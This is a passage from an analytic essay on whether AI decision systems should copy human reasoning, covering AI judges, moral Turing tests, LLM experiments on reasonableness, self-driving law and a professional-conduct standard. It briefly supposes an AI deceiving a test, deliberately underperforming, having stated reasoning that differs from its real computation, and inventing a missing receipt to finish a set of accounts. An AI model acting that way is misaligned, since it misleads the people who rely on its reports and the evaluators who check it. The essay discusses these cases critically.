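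Even if it did well, this would be a reason to copy the doctor's reasoning only if her verdict on the new patients is right. She may never have thought about a patient with four dependents, and on reflection she might agree that four dependents should count for more than one. In that case, the program with the wrong account of her reasoning would have made the better choice.

### A right to a decision based on reasons

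In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if their rulings match those of good human judges word for word. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts exactly what a judge would write by finding patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it orders a man to pay ten shillings, and he asks why. The true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain others, which isn't even an attempt to justify the order. Afrouzi thinks that any AI whose decisions rest on statistical correlations has the same problem, however accurate it becomes.

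He doesn't object to the monster forecasting the stock market, because a human economist relies on correlations too. But we expect a judge to decide *because of* reasons that might justify the decision.

The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge only needs to give persuasive reasons for its ruling and need not explain how it reached it. Afrouzi replies that somebody could also write good reasons for a ruling based on the positions of the planets, and we still shouldn't accept it. This reply is strongest when the law allows several answers. The parties then accept the court's answer partly because of how the court reached it, and they would lose that reason if the court had consulted the planets.

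Human judges are a problem for this argument. Afrouzi admits that a judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones. He answers that we only suspect this of human judges, while we can be certain of it for AI. But the judges' unstated sympathy in the war crimes appeal gives us more than a suspicion. And he is certain about AI because he assumes its reasoning consists only of correlations. He accepts that a judge's reasoning arises from her brain cells without being reducible to them. He denies that anything similar could happen in a computer, but someone who disagrees with him about AI would dispute that.

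His argument also allows an AI to be unlike a human, as long as it bases its decisions on good reasons. An AI judge could meet that requirement even if it weighed the criteria in the parole law in an order no person would think of. A human judge who refused parole because she was irritable would fail it.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by asking whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is limited to morality. The machine passes if the questioner can't identify it more often than by chance.

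They noticed that a machine could fail by being too good, since its behaviour might stand out as better than a person's. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which a judge reads about the actions of a human and a machine without knowing which is which, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the human. This version tests how moral the machine's behaviour is rather than how human it seems, but the standard is still what actual humans do, so a machine could pass while behaving as badly as most people do.

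*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) rejects the test because it rewards imitation. A system could pass by deceiving the questioner, despite poor reasoning, or while behaving worse than it is able to. Arnold and Scheutz would prefer that engineers design systems that state the norms they follow, so people can check the decisions against those norms. This is a better test, but it is hard to apply to LLMs. Keswani and colleagues cite research that found that the step-by-step reasoning an LLM prints often differs from the calculations behind its answer.

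Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions in a simplified form, in which participants read single answers instead of conversing with the AI. The researchers didn't tell the LLM to pose as a human. Participants first rated moral evaluations without knowing that a computer had written some of them, and then guessed the source of each. They rated the LLM's evaluations more highly than the human ones, but they also told the two apart more often than expected by chance. The LLM's answers may have been recognizable because they were too good, as Allen and his co-authors had foreseen.

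### An unhuman way of learning

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five LLMs with 360 people, mostly students, on three standard psychological tests. A different group of 120 people took each test.

| Test | What the player does | Results of the five LLMs | How they differed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
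| Iowa Gambling Task | Learns by trial which of four decks of cards pay best | All did better than people | They relied more on past results and chose more consistently |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Bets on whether a coin is in a red or a blue box | Three did better, one the same, one worse | They changed their bets less as the odds changed |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | Works out a matching rule that changes without warning | Four did better, one the same | Four mostly erred by sticking to the old rule, while people's errors were mostly random |

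The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But the results are good evidence that a decision-maker can do well without learning as people do. In the game with the decks, some decks pay more than others, so it would be odd to want the models to learn more slowly to resemble the students.

The Cambridge test is less clear, because the best strategy there is a matter of opinion. Li and colleagues define it as always betting the maximum, 95% of one's points, on the more common colour. Suppose there are six red boxes and four blue ones, and a player bets 95 of her 100 points on red. If she is right she has 195 points, and if she is wrong she has 5. Her average is 119, more than any smaller bet would give, but she has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. The human players bet little at these odds and more as the odds improved. The two highest-scoring models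 bet about 90% whatever the odds.

Li and colleagues point out that people with addiction or depression often fail to adjust their bets to the risk. Whether the models decided better than the students or only scored more points therefore depends on whether a high average is the right aim, and many people would say it isn't if they could lose their savings.

Parole is more like the betting game than the card game in this respect, because people disagree about its aims. Li and colleagues argue that when nobody can objectively evaluate a choice, what matters is how people make it. Their participants may have agreed, since they showed little interest in help from AI after the tests, even when they learned how well the models had done. This lack of interest is a practical reason to care about how AI systems reason, but it doesn't show that the students' reasoning was better.

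### Two parole systems

A thought experiment can separate human-likeness from the other qualities that people want. Suppose two AI systems each decide the cases of 1,000 prisoners who all deserve parole. Each wrongly refuses 60 of them, and the systems cost the same and explain their decisions equally clearly. System A's mistakes are spread evenly over the day. System B copies the judges it learned from so closely that it reproduces the drop in their approval rate before lunch, making 10 of its mistakes early in a session and 50 late in one.

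System B is more like the judges, but nobody would call it better. If anything it is worse, because the prisoners it hears late can complain that the hour counted against them. If being like humans were valuable in itself, System B would have at least one small advantage to weigh against this complaint, and it is hard to see one.

A defender of human-like reasoning can object that the example is unfair. To decide as humans do, an AI need only weigh the considerations that humans weigh, and judges don't treat the time of day as one. On this view, the drop before lunch interferes with human reasoning and isn't part of it.

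This is a fair objection, so a different example is the judges' fear of newspaper stories, which many of them would call caution. Suppose System B gives this fear the same weight as the judges do, and so refuses parole to more prisoners whose crimes were notorious, while System A ignores notoriety. System B is now more human-like in the strict sense, and some people will prefer it. But they will prefer it because they think public confidence is a good reason to refuse parole. Somebody who thinks it is a bad reason won't change her mind on learning that judges rely on it.

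### Copying human reasoning without its flaws

The natural fix is to copy human reasoning without its flaws. Keswani and colleagues already consider something like this. One of their examples is a system that allocates kidneys as a doctor would while "calm and rested". They also discuss a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They suggest the system could show her the conflict and ask whether it should change its model of her or she should change her decision.

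Letting people decide which of their own habits are mistakes works well for an AI that assists them. If a literary editor wants software that sorts manuscripts by her taste, she is the right person to say which of her habits are mistakes. A judge doesn't have the same authority over her rulings, because the prisoner and the public have a stake in them too. She might also sincerely defend a habit that is a mistake, such as being too cautious about newspaper coverage.

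A designer who wants to leave out the flaws therefore needs a view of which parts of human reasoning are flaws before she starts copying. The model of kidney choices is a good example. Cousins and colleagues assume that the order in which two patients appear makes no difference, so that

P(choose A over B) = 1 − P(choose B over A)

Real people sometimes break this rule. Suppose a doctor tends to favour whichever patient she reads about first. A model that obeys the rule cannot represent her habit. Leaving the habit out is an improvement, but it results from the researchers' assumption, not from anything they learned about the doctor. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal way of deciding, and they ask whether a system that follows those assumptions is aligned with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it.

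Hardly anybody will defend a preference for the first patient, but the federal judges' sympathy for one of the defendants in the war crimes appeal is harder to judge. An engineer who thinks that sympathy is a flaw would remove it, and her system would rule on the conviction without regard to what the defendant was like. Another engineer, who thinks the sympathy shows the judges' experience, would keep it and remove their reluctance to admit it. Both could truthfully say that they had copied what they saw as the judges' reasoning without its flaws, yet their systems would sometimes reach opposite rulings on the same appeal. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that more rulings by the same judges wouldn't settle which engineer was right.

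Many people in the kidney survey wanted an AI that decides as they would, and more than half also rated it essential or very desirable that the AI correct biases they would be prone to. An AI can do both only if it has some way to tell a person's biases from her values.

Once a designer has listed the good and bad reasons for a decision, she can check directly whether a system responds to the good ones and ignores the bad ones. It then matters much less whether the system resembles a human decision-maker. Resemblance is still useful because her list will always be incomplete. If a system reasons about parole in a way that no judge would recognise, it may be leaving out a consideration that judges take for granted, so its decisions deserve a closer look.

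People already seem to judge one another in this way. Keswani and colleagues describe a study of military medics, who have to decide how much danger to accept to reach a wounded patient. The medics were willing to leave such decisions to a colleague who accepted somewhat more or less risk than they did. But medics who ignored a patient's group were often unwilling to leave the decision to a colleague who put his own group first. They objected to his using group membership as a reason, although his reasoning was as human as theirs.

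## The reasonable person and the conscientious professional as standards

A designer who wants human reasoning without its flaws can ask what a better person than the actual judges would do. All 20 judges fell short of this ideal-human standard when they overlooked the old letter in Tomas's file.

In negligence law, courts have long decided whether someone must pay for carelessly harming another person by comparing what they did with what a *reasonable person* would have done in the same circumstances. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that this comparison offers useful guidelines for AI systems that work where human behaviour has set the norm. But lawyers disagree about whether the reasonable person is ordinary or ideal, and only an ideal one would be free of ordinary people's lapses.

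### Ordinary or ideal

Legal theorists often trace the reasonable person to an English case of 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Menlove had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted on his own best judgment and should not suffer for having poor judgment. The court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence and found him liable.

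"Ordinary" suggests that the reasonable person does what most people do. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) describes two standard objections to this statistical view. The first is that it excuses any carelessness that is common enough. A 1932 American case concerned the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, whose owner had not installed a reliable radio. A storm destroyed the cargo, and the owner argued that the court should go by common practice. Judge Learned Hand answered that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The second objection is that the statistical view would make racist beliefs reasonable wherever most people held them.

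Most modern theorists therefore prefer a prescriptive view, on which the reasonable person does what people should do. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, go further and argue that only definitions of this kind are logically acceptable. A well-known version, also from Judge Hand, compares costs and benefits. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

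*B* < *P* × *L*

If a $300 radio would have removed a one-in-100 chance of losing a $50,000 cargo, the expected loss was $500, and the owner should have bought the radio no matter how many other owners did.

The prescriptive view fits other parts of the law poorly. In some places a killer is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if he faced provocation that would have overcome a reasonable person. An ideal person wouldn't kill under any provocation, so this defence makes sense only if courts consider how ordinary people react. Similarly, whether an advertisement misleads a reasonable consumer depends partly on whether it misleads actual consumers.

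Tobia proposes that reasonableness is a mixture of what people do and what they should do. He tested whether ordinary people use the word this way. In his third experiment, 217 Americans considered 13 quantities that matter in law, such as how long a defendant waits for a criminal trial. Some estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and others gave a reasonable amount, with or without instructions to think like a juror. For the trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average wait, ten for the legally reasonable wait and seven for the ideal wait. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. Two smaller experiments with 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television, gave similar results.

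These results count against the view that people simply mean "average" by "reasonable", but less strongly against the view that they mean "ideal". Among participants who did not get the juror instructions, the ideal amounts alone predicted the reasonable amounts almost as well as the ideal and average amounts together. Also, Tobia compared the mean answers of groups. If half the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and half took it to mean ideal, the group's mean would fall in between even though nobody had a mixture in mind.

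If Tobia is right, the reasonable person is only partly an ideal human, and an AI system held to this standard would get an allowance for ordinary human weakness. Some of this allowance would make no sense for an AI. The law on threats, for example, excuses people who give in when a person "of reasonable firmness" would have done so, because fear affects nearly everybody. There is no similar reason to excuse an AI system that gives in to threats. The allowance for the cost of precautions carries over better, since an AI can't take every possible precaution either.

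### Whether LLMs know what people find reasonable

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether LLMs share ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable. He repeated three published experiments with LLMs in place of the participants. Each answer came from a separate session, so a model could not adjust its answer to one version of a case to fit its answer to another. In the main tests, he also told the models to play invented people whose ages, incomes and politics matched those of the American population.

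In the first experiment, the original participants read about four accidents and rated how negligent somebody had been in not taking a precaution. The researcher varied whether the precaution was common and whether it was cheap. Participants rated the person about 5 points more negligent on a 21-point scale if most others took the precaution, but its cost made no significant difference. Arbel gave the accidents to 12 models, each playing 117 people, for a total of 5,616 answers.

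Like people, the models treated common practice as important and cost as minor, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. This is fairly good evidence that they were not just reciting textbooks. But a model that ignored cost altogether would also match people on it. For common practice, the models matched people only in the direction of the effect. The effect was not statistically significant for some models, and among those that played invented people, even the closest moved by 2.6 points, compared with 5 for people. Arbel concludes that the models identify what matters to people better than how much it matters.

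Arbel's second experiment was about a consumer who discovers a $2.99 charge hidden in the fine print. Most of the 12 models gave ratings within one standard deviation of the ordinary participants' average on whether a court would enforce the charge. Half did so on whether the charge was fair, and about four on whether the consumer had consented to it.

This is a lenient test. If people's answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average, so a model passes if its answer is no more unusual than most people's. The original study also questioned people with legal training from Harvard and Yale, and their range overlapped with the ordinary participants'. On fairness, six models fell in the ordinary range, eight in the lawyers' range and three in neither, so five must have matched both groups. For those five, the result can't show that they think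 like ordinary people rather than lawyers.

The third experiment tested whether models reproduce an odd result found in people. A customer buys a gift for charity only to earn reward points, and a shop assistant lies to him about either the points or what is in the box. People thought the lie about the points would matter more to him, but they also thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Arbel tested nine models and put the three best performers in his chart. One of these, GPT-4 Turbo, failed to show the pattern, and so did the six models he left out. That leaves two of the nine, about as many as would show the pattern if a coin toss decided each model's direction on each of the two questions. Arbel acknowledges the selection and calls the result exploratory, but his summary that models reproduce the paradox is too generous.

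### Ninety days in detention

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* is a broader test. The researchers put 25 questions, including Tobia's 13, to 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable amount and half an ideal one. Then they asked 26 models, none newer than 2025, for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each. The models had to reply with a number and no reasoning.

The researchers conclude that the models track people's judgments fairly well. However, the models' answers had a significantly different distribution from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. On 19 they were also significantly higher or lower overall. Many of these differences were small, but not all:

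| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on joining a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

The researchers say that no answer diverged wildly from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 days. They suggest that the models lean towards governments and companies, but note that they didn't design the questions to detect this.

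Another possible explanation is that the models were recalling existing rules. American immigration law gives the government ninety days to remove someone after a removal order, and most models gave 24 hours as a landlord's reasonable notice before entering a flat, a figure common in American housing law. If so, the models' answers reflected what the law often allows, while the participants' answers reflected what they thought fair. The two can differ a lot, and which one an AI system used would matter to a person in detention.

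The models' answers also resembled those of white, male, older and more educated participants slightly more than those of others. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.702 for white participants and 0.686 for the rest. The researchers calculated the significance of these gaps from thousands of simulated draws, and with enough draws even a trivial gap looks significant. The participants' answers differed clearly between groups on only three of the 25 questions.

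### What agreement with ordinary people is good for

Arbel suggests that judges consult LLMs, much as they consult dictionaries, to learn what people find reasonable. In 1999 an American judge had to decide whether a reasonable person would have taken a Pepsi advertisement as a serious offer of a fighter jet in exchange for reward points. She had no data on how the advertisement's teenage audience understood it. A model that predicted their reactions well would have been useful, because the answer depended on what people actually think. Arbel wants courts to disclose the model and the instructions they used, so that both sides can challenge them.

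For negligence, predicting ordinary opinion well could be a disadvantage. The participants in the first experiment judged people by common practice and hardly considered cost. They would probably have been lenient toward the owner of a tug that had no radio at a time when few tugs had one, and a model that copied them would have been too. Judge Hand was not lenient, so on the prescriptive view the model would make the same mistake as ordinary people.

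A correct answer about reasonableness also doesn't show that a system will behave reasonably. An LLM might describe exactly how a careful bookkeeper handles a missing receipt and then invent one when it has to finish a set of accounts. Evaluators therefore have to examine what an AI does to find out whether it meets the ideal-human standard.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain has written an ideal-human standard for machines into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

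The first requirement is stricter than requiring self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver. Suppose human drivers as a whole cause ten crashes over some distance, and sober, awake and attentive drivers would cause six. Self-driving cars that cause eight over the same distance are safer than the average driver but less safe than careful and competent ones. The second requirement is closer to the outcome standard because it compares the roads with these cars to the roads without them. Cars that cause eight crashes might meet it if they replace typical drivers rather than unusually good ones.

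Accident records don't identify which drivers were careful and competent, so using such drivers as the standard for a self-driving car depends on judgments about what care requires. Somebody has to decide whether to leave out drivers who were speeding slightly, or who were tired but not asleep, and each exclusion lowers the number of crashes that the car is allowed to cause.

A car with a low crash rate can also make mistakes that no careful driver would make. British criminal law already judges human motorists against a competent and careful driver, but it applies the test to what the motorist did on a particular occasion. A self-driving car might crash half as often as careful people do, but occasionally drive into a pedestrian in broad daylight because it classifies her as a shadow. It would meet the standard on average but not on that occasion. Both results matter, since the public needs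 the first to decide whether to allow the cars, and the pedestrian's family needs the second to know whether the car drove badly.

If self-driving cars become much safer than people, a careful human may be too low a standard. Valentin Jeutner, a legal scholar at Lund University, discusses proposals to replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable robot" or "reasonable AI". Such a standard would rise as the technology improved. But if it were based on what most AI systems do, it would excuse any fault they all share, just as common practice would have excused the tug without a radio.

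### The professional in Claude's position

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses an ideal-human standard for a much wider range of conduct. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave, Anthropic suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust the answer for the ways Claude differs from a human. Anthropic's examples of professional conduct include doing careful work when nobody will check it, being honest about mistakes, and not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf.

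The test uses a conscientious professional rather than an average one, so Claude should refuse to leave an embarrassing loan out of a client's report even if many accountants would quietly omit it. The test also draws on generations of thought within the professions about what to do when a client asks for something improper.

The adjustment has a precedent in negligence law. Courts compare a blind man's conduct with that of a careful blind man, who couldn't see a hole in the pavement but would, for example, use a cane. Similarly, Anthropic lists facts about Claude's situation that a human professional rarely faces together. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, some people repeatedly try to trick it, and copies of the same model tend to make the same choices.

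Sometimes the adjustment overrides the professional standard. A conscientious employee who discovers serious fraud, and whose managers ignore it, may eventually report it to the authorities. Anthropic tells Claude to more or less rule out such unauthorised reporting for now, and acknowledges that this can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no way to handle reports from an AI. These reasons are sensible, but they come from facts about AI, not from the ideal of a professional. Two people could accept the same ideal and disagree about nearly every difficult case because they adjust it differently.

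### Hard cases

Conscientious professionals often disagree. Suppose all 20 judges had phoned the rehabilitation programme, learned that Tomas still had his place, and then split 14 to six in favour of release. In English negligence law, a 1957 ruling held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A later ruling added that the opinion must be logically defensible. The same test would accept either decision about Tomas from a judge who had checked the facts.

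An AI system that takes the minority view therefore meets the standard in any one case. But if it decides every case, it refuses to release any of the men like Tomas, whereas the 20 judges would have released about 70% of them. One judge's reasonable view becomes a rule that nobody voted for. A conscientious adviser who knew that her profession was divided would say so to the person deciding the case, and an AI system can do the same as long as a person still makes the decision.

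Other situations have no human precedent. Suppose one copy of a model prepares a company's invoices and another copy approves the payments. No accountant has ever had to check the work of her own duplicate. If the first copy is like a colleague, the second can give its work some trust, and a second check is useful. If the first copy is like the accountant herself, the second copy's approval is worth very little, because people shouldn't sign off their own work. The second analogy is better, since both copies are likely to overlook the same error, but we know that only from studying AI systems, not from thinking harder about accountants. Judge Hand faced a similar problem with radios. They were too new for common practice to guide him, so he had to consider what they could prevent.

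A third difficulty is that an AI often can't tell whom it is serving. A pharmacist who gets a strange question about a dangerous dose can look at the customer, ask for a prescription or call the doctor. An AI may have only a sentence from someone who claims to be a nurse. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them.

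For example, suppose 1,000 people ask the question, of whom 995 are carers or students and five intend harm. If an answer is worth 1 unit to each honest person, and each of the five would use it to do 100 units of damage, answering does 995 units of good and 500 of harm, so it is the better policy. If each of the five could do 1,000 units of damage, the harm would be 5,000 units and the system should refuse, although 99.5% of the people asking are honest. The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows them, but the real choice also involves weighing the total good against the total harm.

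Here the AI is better compared to a pharmacist who writes the leaflet inside the packet than to one at a counter, because the leaflet writer can't see her readers either and has to choose one text for all of them. This comparison keeps the standard human and makes it more useful.

The same change helps with a system that holds thousands of conversations at once. A doctor who mentions her political opinions to a patient influences one voter, but a model that does so with everybody might influence an election. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on all sides and usually keep such opinions to themselves. These professionals are a closer match than the doctor, though none of them speaks to as many people. Such a system also repeats its errors across conversations, so it has reason to be more cautious than any of these professionals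 needs to be.

### Too vague to measure against

Critics can object that nobody can measure an AI system against a person who doesn't exist. Two engineers may sincerely ask what a conscientious professional would do and picture different people, probably people much like themselves. Arbel cites an experiment in which participants judging harmful acts relied more on what they would have done than on what a reasonable person would do. He also cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran's remark that the reasonable person often looks suspiciously like the judge.

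Defenders of the reasonable person standard usually reply to the charge of vagueness that courts have applied it since at least 1837, and in some form perhaps since 1703, without a definition that everyone accepts. Scholars also disagree about how vague it is. Tobia et al. (2025) describe the traditional view that "reasonable" is a flexible word with no common core across its uses, let alone across cultures. They propose that it does have a shared core, and designed a cross-cultural study to test this.

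Even a vague standard can give clear answers in many cases. People who disagree about whether Tomas should go free can agree that a careful judge would check the date on the letter. Researchers can also measure decisions against the standard. A researcher could hide which decisions came from an AI system and which from people, then ask experienced professionals to mark each one as acceptable or not and explain why. Decisions that nearly all of them reject would count as failures, and decisions on which they split would fall within reasonable disagreement. Because this method relies on professionals' views of what someone *should* do, not on what they do themselves, it avoids copying their lapses, though not their shared biases.

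The legal history of the reasonable person standard gives less support for using it to judge AI than it seems to, because courts don't apply the standard by intuition alone. Each side argues for its own account of what a reasonable person would do, a jury or judge with no stake in the result chooses between them, and a higher court can reverse the choice. Past cases then limit what later courts can decide. These procedures do much to make a vague standard usable, and an AI developer doesn't get them just by adopting the standard's wording.

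Self-driving cars in Britain will need authorisation from the government. An AI company that writes its own standard of professional conduct, and alone decides whether its model has met it, has no such check. The company is in effect asking the public to judge it by its own best judgment, as Menlove asked the court to judge him by his.
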